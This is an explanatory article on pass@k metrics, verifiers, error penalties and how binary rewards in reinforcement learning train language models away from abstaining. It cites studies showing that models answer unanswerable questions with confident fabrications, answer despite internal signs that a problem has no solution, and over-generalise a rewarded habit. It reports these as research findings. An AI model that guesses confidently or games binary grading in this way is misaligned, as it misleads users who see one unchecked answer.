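# Guessing instead of abstaining when failed AI attempts cost nothing

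## Attempts, verifiers and the choice to abstain

Large language models can give a different response each time they run on the same question, and some of those responses are wrong. Developers often take advantage of this variety by running a model several times on one task, checking the results automatically and keeping one that passes. In this setup, a wrong response wastes only computing time and "I don't know" earns no credit, so a model scores best by guessing every time. But the same model may also serve people who see a single unchecked response, and for them a confident wrong guess can be worse than no answer.

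A user wants the birth date of a minor public figure, and a model has a one-in-four chance of producing the right one on each run. If a program runs the model eight times and submits each date to a registry that only confirms or rejects proposed dates, the chance that at least one is right is about 90%. The user receives either a confirmed date or a notice that none passed, so she never sees the wrong ones. If the model instead runs once and its date goes straight to her, she has a three-in-four chance of receiving a wrong date that looks exactly like a right one. An answer of "I'm not sure" would then warn her to look elsewhere, whereas with the registry it would only waste one of the eight runs.

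A real test came close to the second arrangement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the lead author, and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Counting repeated attempts

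An attempt is one complete response to a task, produced without access to the other responses to it. A verifier is whatever accepts or rejects an attempt. It can be a program, a reference answer or a judge, which may be a language model. The success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt at a given task is correct (0.25 in the birthday example). Best-of-k use means running k attempts and delivering one that the verifier accepts. Single-attempt use means running one attempt and delivering it without a verifier checking it.

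One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With k = 1 this is p, and researchers call it pass@1. For any p above zero, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, adopted the measure from Kulal and colleagues (2019) and used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python. Their test set, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written programming problems, each with several unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected one). The paper gives Codex's probability of solving three of the problems in a single attempt: 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With eight attempts, Codex is almost certain to solve the first, while its probability of solving the second is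 about 0.77 and the third only 0.04. With a hundred attempts, the probability for the third rises to about 0.39.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for its individual problems. It cannot be computed from the average pass@1, because the probability of success varies between problems. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had a success probability of 0.288, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them. The actual figure is lower because many problems had a tiny probability of success.

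In practice p is unknown, and evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a sample. Chen and colleagues generate n attempts per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a model makes four attempts, one of them is correct, and the evaluator wants pass@2. Four attempts form six pairs, and three of those pairs leave out the correct attempt, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed success rate of 1/4 into the first formula, which yields 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and it errs on the low side. The counting method is free of that bias because every pair is itself a fair trial of two attempts, and the estimate averages over all such trials. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) builds its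 proof on the same averaging, and also shows that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k.

Everything here assumes that the attempts are independent draws for the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a mistake that violates this assumption, in which evaluators treat a single program's test cases as separate attempts and use the number of tests as n. The result looks like a pass@k score but gives no information about what a second attempt would have achieved.

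### Where a verifier exists

Code with unit tests is the standard example of a task with a verifier. Formal mathematics is another, since a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof mechanically. Maths problems with known answers also qualify, but the reference answers exist because somebody has already solved the problems. A developer who trains or tests a model on old competition questions therefore has a verifier, while a user who brings a new question usually doesn't.

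Outside these settings, there is often no verifier. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point to open-ended writing, where many responses are acceptable and correctness is hard to define. For most readers, medical advice, biographies and summaries of legal disputes fall into this category. Even within one product, the same model can have a verifier at some times and not at others. Chen and colleagues give the example of code completion in an editor, where the tool shows one suggestion as the user types and no unit tests exist yet.

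Their experiments also suggest how much of the benefit comes from the verifier. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt, and 77.5% with a hundred attempts and the unit tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word), without running the tests, it solved 44.5%. So a hundred attempts without a verifier achieved less than a fifth of the gain. The formula for pass@k describes what a user receives only if something can recognise the correct attempt.

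### Scoring an abstention

An abstention is a response that declines to answer because the model is unsure, such as "I don't know". Whether a guess can score worse than an abstention depends on the grading. Binary grading gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including abstentions, so a guess never scores below an abstention (see the proof in the next section). Kalai and colleagues found binary grading in nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, which uses unit tests to check a model's repairs to real software.

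The same 0-or-1 verdict can serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts tasks, a verifier computes a reward for each attempt, and the training algorithm (GRPO is a common one) adjusts the model so that highly rewarded attempts become more likely. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) notes that the average of a binary reward equals the success probability, p. The usual form of this training therefore increases p.

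A grader who wants abstention to be worth something can charge for mistakes. Let a correct answer earn 1 point and an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer lose L points, the error penalty. An answer with success probability p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p turns the condition into p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L / (1 + L).

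The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. A grader who wants answers only when confidence is above a given t should set the penalty at L = t/(1 − t).

| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t | Expected score of an answer with p = 0.25 | Expected score of an answer with p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.5 | −1 |

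The first row is binary grading: the threshold is zero, and any chance of being right justifies an answer. With a penalty of 1 the birthday guess already loses to silence, while an answer with an 80% chance stays worthwhile until the penalty passes 4. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold. Their own formula gives 3, as Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out.)

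The rule is much older than language models. The source usually cited is Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which concerns machines that sort patterns into classes and may reject an ambiguous one. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate the rule for two classes, where the machine rejects whenever the more likely class has a probability below a threshold set by the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. In a common modern version, the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, and the machine answers only when that probability is above 1 − c. This is the same rule in different units, with c equal to 1/(1 + L), so a rejection penalty of 0.2 corresponds to an error penalty of L = 4 and a threshold of 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points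 out that in this case, once the probability is known to exceed 0.8, the decision is the same whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

Papers on language models use several scales for this rule, which can make their numbers look incompatible. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Moon describes a version that gives 1, 0 and t respectively. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the same version in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. Each scale can be converted to any other by multiplying all three scores by the same positive number, adding the same number to each, or both. Neither step changes which choice is better, so the threshold stays at t.

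### Calibration, stated confidence and spread

To act on the incentive a scoring rule supplies, a model needs a usable estimate of p, its own chance of being right. The model should therefore be calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration can only be judged over many predictions. For example, a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on fifty different days is calibrated if it rains on about thirty-five of them and her other percentages are equally accurate.

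To abstain on the right questions, a model must be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and calibration alone does not ensure this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every question. According to the table, it should therefore answer every question when the penalty is 1 and none when the penalty is 3.

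There is little published evidence on either property for current systems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them, although the 2023 GPT-4 report had included them. They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

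"Confidence" can also mean either stated confidence or spread. Stated confidence is the certainty a response expresses in words or numbers, such as "definitely 3 July", "possibly 3 July" or "3 July, about 30% sure". Spread is how much a model's repeated attempts differ from one another. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates without expressing doubt about any of them, so its spread was wide and its stated confidence was high. A model could also give the same date every time while saying each time that it is unsure.

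Best-of-k sampling depends on the attempts differing from one another, since eight copies of one wrong date are no more useful than one. Chen and colleagues saw this effect when choosing the temperature, the setting that controls how random each choice of token is. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. The confidence stated in an attempt doesn't affect whether it passes. A registry that checks dates treats "possibly 3 July" and "definitely 3 July" the same way, provided that the program submitting them extracts only the date.

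In single-attempt use, by contrast, the user never sees the other dates the model might have produced, so she can judge the response only by its wording. A hedged guess suits both situations because it gives a verifier a date to check, which an outright abstention does not, and still warns a reader who has no verifier. To score well on pass@k, a model therefore needs to give answers that vary across attempts, but it doesn't need to sound sure of them.

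## Why an abstaining attempt adds nothing when only the best one counts

The program that submits eight dates to the registry delivers a confirmed date if any of the eight is right, and the number of wrong ones makes no difference. The attempts don't need to have the same success probability. Some may run with different instructions or settings, and some may abstain. Write p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_k for their chances of being correct. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of the separate chances of failure, so the chance of delivering a correct answer is

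1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k).

The registry can't confirm "I don't know", so an abstention has a success probability of 0. It contributes a factor of 1 to the product, which leaves the result unchanged. A guess contributes a factor of 1 − p, which is below 1 if the guess has any chance of being right. Replacing an abstention with a guess therefore never lowers the chance of success, and raises it unless the guess has no chance of being right or another attempt is already certain to be right.

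If two of three attempts are guesses that each have a one-in-four chance of being right, and the third abstains, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375. If the third attempt instead gives a date with only a 2% chance of being right, this rises to 1 − 0.75² × 0.98, or about 0.449. The gain of 0.011 is the 2% chance that the new date is right multiplied by the 56% chance that the other two are both wrong. The marginal value of a guess is the chance that it is right while every other attempt is wrong.

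Independence simplifies the calculation, but the argument holds without it. The chance that at least one attempt is right equals the chance that some other attempt is right plus this attempt's marginal value. The first part doesn't depend on what this attempt does. The marginal value is the chance that this attempt is right and all the others are wrong, so it can't be negative. It is zero if the guess can't be right, or if it is right only when another attempt is too, as with a date the program has already submitted. Even then, guessing does no worse than abstaining. In game theory, one option weakly dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other players do, and sometimes better. If we treat the other attempts as the other players, guessing weakly dominates abstaining.

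### Observation 1 and the single attempt

With k = 1 there are no other attempts, so the marginal value of a guess is its probability of success. Kalai and colleagues prove in their Observation 1 that, under binary grading, the best response in this case is never an abstention. They assume that a question has a finite list of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions, and that the grader gives 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other response. The model has the list but can only assign probabilities to which responses earn the point. The result holds whatever those probabilities are.

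At least one of a finite number of possible responses will earn the point, so their individual chances of earning it add up to at least 1. At least one response must therefore have a positive chance, while an abstention has none. For example, there are 366 possible birthdays, so the best guess has at least a 1-in-366 chance even if the model has no information about the person.

This result is slightly stronger than "guessing is never worse", because it guarantees that some guess is strictly better than abstaining. The same reasoning applies to several attempts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the dates already submitted are wrong, and 363 dates remain untried. Those dates share the 50%, so guessing at least one of them would raise the chance of a correct attempt by 0.5/363 or more, about 0.14%. Until the attempts have covered every possible answer, some untried guess is strictly better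 than abstaining.

The proof does depend on the assumption that some answer is right. Kalai and colleagues mention BBQ, a social-bias benchmark with many questions whose listed correct answer is that nobody can tell. "I don't know" earns the point on those questions, so it isn't an abstention in the proof's sense. Access to a search engine doesn't change the result, because binary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer, as Kalai and colleagues point out in the earlier version of the paper.

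Kalai and colleagues showed how the incentive affects a ranking by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, scored one attempt at a time. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the remaining 63.2%. The older o4-mini declined only 2.6% and answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, so it had higher accuracy but nearly four times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with the scoring stated in the question, including that an abstention earned nothing. GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, while its error rate rose to 76.7%. The new instructions thus added about six correct answers and 56 wrong ones per hundred questions, and binary grading counts only the correct ones.

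### What more attempts add

With one attempt, the incentive to guess at an unlikely answer is small. A guess with a 5% chance of being right adds 0.05 points on average, and a developer might happily give that up for fewer errors. With twenty independent guesses at 5% each, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, while twenty abstentions would score zero. The gain shrinks from 5 percentage points for the first guess to 1.9 for the twentieth, but every guess raises the chance of success.

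With several attempts, a small increase in p raises pass@k most on the questions where a model would have most reason to abstain. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) uses the slope of the pass@k formula, k(1 − p)^(k−1), which is how fast pass@k rises with p on a given question. With one attempt the slope is 1 everywhere, so an improvement counts the same on an easy question as on a hard one. With twenty attempts it is 20 when p is zero, about 7.5 when p is 0.05, and almost zero when p is 0.5, because a model that is right half the time will almost certainly succeed within twenty attempts anyway. A model that always abstains on a question has p = 0. If it starts guessing and is right once in a hundred attempts, its pass@k on that question rises by one percentage point with a single attempt and by about 18 with twenty.

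Error penalties also stop mattering when a perfect verifier checks multiple attempts. The confidence threshold of L/(1 + L) applies only if wrong answers reach the user. A perfect verifier rejects all of them, so the penalty is never incurred, and the best policy is to guess every time, however large the penalty is.

This protection exists because the verifier rejects wrong dates and the program can then deliver nothing. If the program had to submit a rejected date when all eight failed, the penalty would apply once to the whole batch. Eight guesses, each with a one in four chance of being right, have a 90% chance of including the right date, so with a penalty of 3 their expected score is about 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.6. That is still better than eight abstentions, even though each guess is far below the 0.75 chance of being right that would justify making it alone. To discourage guessing, a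 penalty has to apply to each attempt, and it then competes with the reward for the best one (see the later section on rewards that make abstaining pay).

### Three candidate dates and four attempts

Observation 1 rules out abstaining but does not determine which guess to make. With one attempt, the model should give the most likely answer. With several, repeating that answer wastes attempts, so the model should spread them across different answers.

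Suppose a model has narrowed a birthday down to three dates. It gives 4 March a probability of 0.6, 4 May 0.3 and 9 August 0.1. These probabilities are accurate, meaning that across a hundred questions that look alike to the model, its first choice is right on sixty, its second on thirty and its third on ten. The program makes four attempts using the same model and instructions. No attempt has access to the others, so they can differ only by chance.

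If every attempt gives 4 March, the chance of success is 0.6 whether there is one attempt or four, because the answers are either all right or all wrong. Putting p = 0.6 into the pass@k formula would wrongly give 0.97 for four attempts.

Now let each attempt pick its date at random, with chances x₁, x₂ and x₃ that add up to 1. If 4 March is the right date, all four attempts miss it with probability (1 − x₁)⁴, and likewise for the other two. Averaging over the three possibilities gives

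pass@4 = 0.6[1 − (1 − x₁)⁴] + 0.3[1 − (1 − x₂)⁴] + 0.1[1 − (1 − x₃)⁴].

At the best mix, moving a little probability from one date to another can't help, so an extra guess must be worth the same on all three dates. A guess at a date with probability q and share x is worth q(1 − x)³, the chance that the date is right and the other three attempts miss it. Each 1 − x therefore equals a constant α divided by the cube root of q. The three values of 1 − x add up to 2, because the shares add up to 1. The cube roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are 0.843, 0.669 and 0.464, so α is about 0.414 and the shares are about 0.51, 0.38 and 0.11.

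With these shares, the chance that all four attempts miss is 0.6 × 0.49⁴ + 0.3 × 0.62⁴ + 0.1 × 0.89⁴, or about 0.14, so pass@4 is 0.86. The chance that any single attempt is right is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 0.38 + 0.1 × 0.11, or 0.43.

| How each attempt chooses its date | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 March | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| In proportion to the probabilities (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.46 | 0.85 |
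| Best mix for four attempts (0.51, 0.38, 0.11) | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Each date equally often | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Best mix, but abstaining one time in four | 0.32 | 0.76 |

Most of the gain comes from spreading the attempts across different dates, and the exact mix matters much less. Picking dates in proportion to their probabilities is almost as good as the optimum. Abstaining one time in four lowers pass@4 by ten percentage points, because each abstention gives up a date that the other attempts might have missed. If a model always gave 4 March when it answered, the same rate of abstention would lower pass@4 only from 0.600 to 0.598, because at least one other attempt would nearly always give that date.

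The best mix depends on the number of attempts. With two, the shares are 67% for 4 March, 33% for 4 May and nothing for 9 August, which is too unlikely to be worth taking chances from the other two. With twenty, they are 36%, 34% and 30%. As the number of attempts grows, the top answer's share falls from 100% towards a third, and pass@1 falls with it, from 0.60 with one attempt to 0.35 with twenty.

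*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern in general form. It derives an upper and a lower limit on the probability that the best policy gives to its top answer, and both limits fall as the number of attempts grows. (The printed upper limit is slightly too low for the three dates, at 0.49 when the actual optimum is 0.51, but this doesn't change the direction of the effect.) The paper also gives a simpler example with two questions. One model is always right on the first and always wrong on the second, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. Another is right 10% of the time on each question, so it scores 10% with one attempt but overtakes the first model at seven.

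The main experiment by Chen, Raventós and colleagues suggests that ordinary training can make a model repeat itself more. They trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on 12,000 competition maths problems, using the standard method of raising the probability of the reference answer, and tested it on 500 others. The model had to answer without showing any working. Between the first and fourth pass through the training data, the success rate with one attempt rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, while the rate with about 4,000 attempts fell from 82.5% to 63.0%. Over the same period the model put increasing probability on its top answer, and most of its very confident answers were wrong. A success rate of 82.5% from a model that is right 4% of the time probably includes many lucky hits on short numerical answers. Under the theory, such a model should aim for those hits. The effect was much weaker when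 the researchers trained the model on worked solutions. With 64 attempts, the success rate rose from 51.2% after one pass to 61.7% after three, then slipped to 60.9% after five.

### The price of not coordinating

If the four attempts were coordinated, they could cover 4 March, 4 May and 9 August between them, and the chance of success would be 1. The best uncoordinated mix of guesses reaches 0.86 because sometimes all four are wrong.

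The formula for the best mix comes from work on animals looking for food. In *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, Collet and Korman (2018) consider k individuals who each choose one of several feeding sites without knowing where the others are going. The group's success is the total value of the sites that at least one individual visits. This is the same sum as the one above, with the value of a site in place of the probability of a date. Collet and Korman prove that there is exactly one best mix, and that it always achieves more than 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what a fully coordinated group would get from the k best sites. In *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, Korman and Rodeh (2017) study a related problem in which several searchers each open boxes one after another to find a treasure. When every box is equally likely to hold it, searchers who can't communicate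 take about twice as long as a coordinated team.

Collet and Korman also find a reward rule under which individuals acting selfishly follow the best mix. An individual receives the full value of a site if nobody else went there, and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward equals the marginal value of its visit. Any other rule in the family they study, such as splitting the value equally among the visitors, falls short of the best mix for at least some sets of sites. If every visitor receives a site's full value however many others go there, they all go to the best site. In the birthday example, that rule gives every correct attempt one point, which is how binary grading scores attempts taken one at a time. Each attempt then does best by answering 4 March, and four attempts together succeed 60% of the time.

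### When abstaining pays again

The argument so far assumes that a failed attempt carries no penalty. If each guess carries a penalty c relative to abstaining, measured as a fraction of a correct answer's value, a guess is worth making only when its marginal value is above c. For guesses with a 5% chance of being correct and a penalty of 0.03 each, the tenth guess adds 0.0315 and is worth making, but the eleventh adds only 0.0299, so every attempt after the tenth should abstain. If the penalty is above 0.05, no guess is worth making. Collet and Korman leave the equivalent penalty, the energy an animal spends reaching a site, to future work.

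Abstaining saves computing time only if the model does it early. A model that declines to answer after a long calculation has already used that time, and giving the answer would take almost no more.

It also matters whether the attempts run at the same time or one after another. A program that stops at the first accepted answer makes an eleventh attempt only if the first ten fail, so the chance of needing that attempt reduces its expected cost and its expected benefit by the same factor. If each guess is known to have a 5% chance of success, the eleventh is worth making at any cost below 0.05, just like the first. In practice the probability is not known, and a run of failures is a reason to lower the estimate.

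Barakat and colleagues write that pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, remains important partly because time and money are limited, verifiers don't cover every task, and developers need a single answer to fall back on.

The other condition is that wrong attempts don't harm the selection. Majority voting doesn't meet it, because two matching wrong dates outvote a single right one, and replacing one of the wrong dates with an abstention would have helped. A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers doesn't meet it either, because a guess can then lead the user to see a false date instead of a notice that no attempt passed.

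## How binary rewards train abstention away

RLVR makes highly rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. If answers sometimes earn a point and abstentions never do, abstention becomes rarer with each update, whether or not the model calculates the value of a guess. The model also learns to abstain less on questions that have no answer, even though the rewards on those questions provide no signal for changing its behavior.

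### One group of eight attempts

GRPO takes a group of attempts at the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get that attempt's advantage. It then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

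Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times. Two attempts are correct, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". The rewards add up to 2, so the average is 0.25.

| Kind of attempt | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.5 |
| Wrong | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −1.0 |
| Abstaining | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The update makes the particular wrong answers less likely but increases the model's overall tendency to answer, even though a wrong attempt has the same advantage as an abstention. This happens because correct and wrong attempts both count as answering, and the six answers have a total advantage of +0.5, compared with −0.5 for the two abstentions.

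The same is true of every group that contains at least one correct attempt and at least one abstention. If g of the n attempts answer and c of those are correct, the average reward is c/n, and the advantages of the answers add up to c − g × c/n, or c(n − g)/n, which is always positive in such a group. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. Here, it turns 0.75 and −0.25 into 1.73 and −0.58.

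### How strongly each question pushes

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, calculate the average size of this effect when a model chooses between two kinds of response. Let h be the chance that the model answers rather than abstains, and a the chance that an answer is correct when it gives one. (The success probability p of an attempt is then h × a.) An attempt that answers has an expected reward of a, while the expected reward of any other attempt in the group is ha. The group average includes the attempt's own reward, so its expected advantage is (n − 1)/n times the difference between a and ha. On average nh attempts answer, and their total expected advantage is

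(n − 1)h(1 − h)a.

Bottman and Oblomkov call this total the group's push. It determines how far the update raises the log-odds of answering, log(h/(1 − h)), on that question. In their general formula, the last factor is the gap in expected reward between the two kinds of response. With binary rewards an abstention earns nothing, so the gap is simply a. A model that answers three times in four and is right in a third of its answers has an average push of 7 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 1/3, or 0.44. (The group in the table came to 0.5. The average is a little lower because the number of each kind of attempt varies between groups.)

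Binary rewards push the model toward answering whenever it sometimes abstains and has any chance of answering correctly. An error penalty would push it toward abstaining once the accuracy of its answers fell below the confidence threshold, but binary rewards never do.

However, the push away from abstention is proportional to accuracy. If the model abstains equally often on two questions, the push is eighty times as strong on one it answers with 80% accuracy as on one it answers with 1% accuracy. Most of the push therefore comes from questions where answering makes sense anyway. The factor h(1 − h) is largest when the model answers half the time and shrinks as either answering or abstaining becomes rare, so the last few abstentions disappear slowly.

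In the formula, answering or abstaining is a single choice made at the start of the response. This is a simplification for models that reason at length before deciding whether to answer.

### Questions that no attempt solves

If none of the eight attempts is correct, every reward is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. The group then has no effect on the model, whether it consists of eight wild guesses or eight abstentions. On a question that the model gets right in one attempt out of a hundred, 92% of groups (0.99⁸) receive only zero rewards. On a question with no correct answer, all groups do, unless the developer rewards abstention there.

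PPO, an older algorithm that some of the experiments below use, compares each reward with a second model's prediction instead of the group's average. If that prediction is too high for an unsolvable question, every attempt receives the same negative advantage, which on average favours neither guessing nor abstaining.

Binary rewards therefore don't directly train a model to answer unanswerable questions. If the model abstains on them less often as training proceeds, the cause has to be updates from questions it can sometimes solve.

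### How the habit spreads

The same weights produce the response to every question, so an update from a solvable problem can change the response to an unsolvable one. Bottman and Oblomkov derive the size of this spillover. For each question, the gradient of the log-odds of answering is a list of how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower those log-odds. The inner product of two questions' gradients is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it is large and positive if the same changes in the weights make the model more likely to answer both. To a first approximation, an update on one question shifts the log-odds on another by the product of the step size, the push and this inner product.

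They measured inner products for choices between two verdicts, not for abstention. In one task, a model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules. Updates from cases where it did follow moved the verdict on cases where it didn't about as far as those cases' own updates did (the ratio was 1.03). In another experiment, they trained a coding model only on programs with bugs, using a reward that favoured reporting a bug and giving an input that exposed it. Before training, the model recognised 80% of correct programs as correct. After 30 steps, it called all of them buggy. This was a single run, but it is an example of a habit spreading to cases that were absent from training.

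Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) provide more direct evidence about abstention in *Abstain-R1*. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. In one comparison, they varied only the reward for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question. When this response scored 0, the trained model abstained on 82.4% of the unanswerable test questions, compared with 68.1% when the response scored −1. The reward for abstaining on unanswerable questions didn't change, so the difference presumably came from the answerable ones. However, a score of −0.5 gave 63.9%, so abstention didn't fall steadily as the penalty grew, and some of the variation may be chance.

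### Abstention before and after training

The most direct test is to compare the same model before and after training on solvable problems. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) did this with four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using PPO and about 40,000 competition maths problems. Each prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The rewards were binary, so that reply earned no reward.

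They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 maths word problems, 1,032 factual questions (such as where all aliens are located), and 246 competition problems that they had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a condition. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 8% of the word problems, down from 30%. Abstention fell for every model on every test set, including the factual questions, even though the training had contained only maths. In eleven of the twelve cases, it ended below 10%.

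One of the altered problems involves a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard. Somebody erases one, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The original problem specifies that the set starts with 1. Without that condition, many sets fit, so there is no single answer. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

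Shi and colleagues count only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the required answer format. A response that pointed out the missing condition in other words would count as a failure to abstain, so part of the measured fall could be a change in wording. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader measure. A language model judges whether each response abstains, and asking for missing information or expressing uncertainty counts. The judge was right on 88% of a sample that the researchers labelled by hand. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In the paper's example, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give when the prescription is per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

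Kirichenko and colleagues could measure abstention after each stage of training for Tülu 3, a series of open models, because its developers released a copy from every stage. Abstention mostly rose in both of the first two stages, in which the model imitated example responses and then learned from people's or models' preferences between pairs of responses. It fell in the last stage, RLVR on maths and on instructions that a program can check. The larger, 70-billion-parameter version gave consistent results.

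On questions with missing context, however, abstention dropped sharply in the first stage, before the model had received any verifiable reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example responses covered too few questions of this kind.

Their headline figure, an average drop of 24%, is less closely connected to RLVR. It compares two reasoning models (models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer), DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the instruction-following models from which their developers started. Both learned to reason by imitating the written reasoning of other models, not by training on verifiable rewards themselves. They may have picked up the habit of answering from the models they imitated. Long reasoning might also reduce abstention by itself. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave s1.1 a larger reasoning budget, its accuracy rose, while its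 abstention stayed level on one dataset and fell on another.

Liang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, two large models that share a base model. R1's further training relied heavily on GRPO with verifiable rewards.

| Test set | V3 abstains on unanswerable questions | R1 abstains on unanswerable questions | V3 abstains on answerable questions | R1 abstains on answerable questions |
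|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 58.4% | 52.2% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| Abstain-QA | 31.2% | 9.1% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| SelfAware | 72.1% | 63.8% | not reported | not reported |

R1 abstains less often in every comparison, although the gap is modest on two of the three sets. It is also more accurate on the answerable questions in Abstain-QA, at 83.4% against 77.5%, so at least some of the other model's extra abstentions were unnecessary. The two models differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from RLVR.

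Models that answer these questions may still detect that something is wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the models' reasoning than in their final responses. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't use it to abstain. This fits the push formula, in which training can change the decision to answer without erasing anything else the model has learned.

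Evidence from newer models is more limited but supports the same conclusion. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models and attributes the reasoning models' weaker abstention to their reasoning training. The seven reasoning models in its tests also wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. The models it examines most closely, including Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Nemotron-3-nano, have only 4 to 8 billion parameters. Recent models don't inevitably lose the ability to abstain, since GPT-5-mini declined far more questions than the older o4-mini in the SimpleQA comparison described earlier.

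### Confidence in right and wrong attempts

A model that has stopped abstaining could still be useful if its confidence showed which answers to trust. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, find that this signal also deteriorates during GRPO training. They measure confidence by the average probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its own response. They then pair correct and incorrect attempts at the same question and calculate the AUC, the share of pairs in which the correct attempt has the higher confidence. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math models on maths problems, accuracy on held-out problems rose steadily while the AUC fell. The same happened with GSPO, a related algorithm that also computes advantages from rewards alone.

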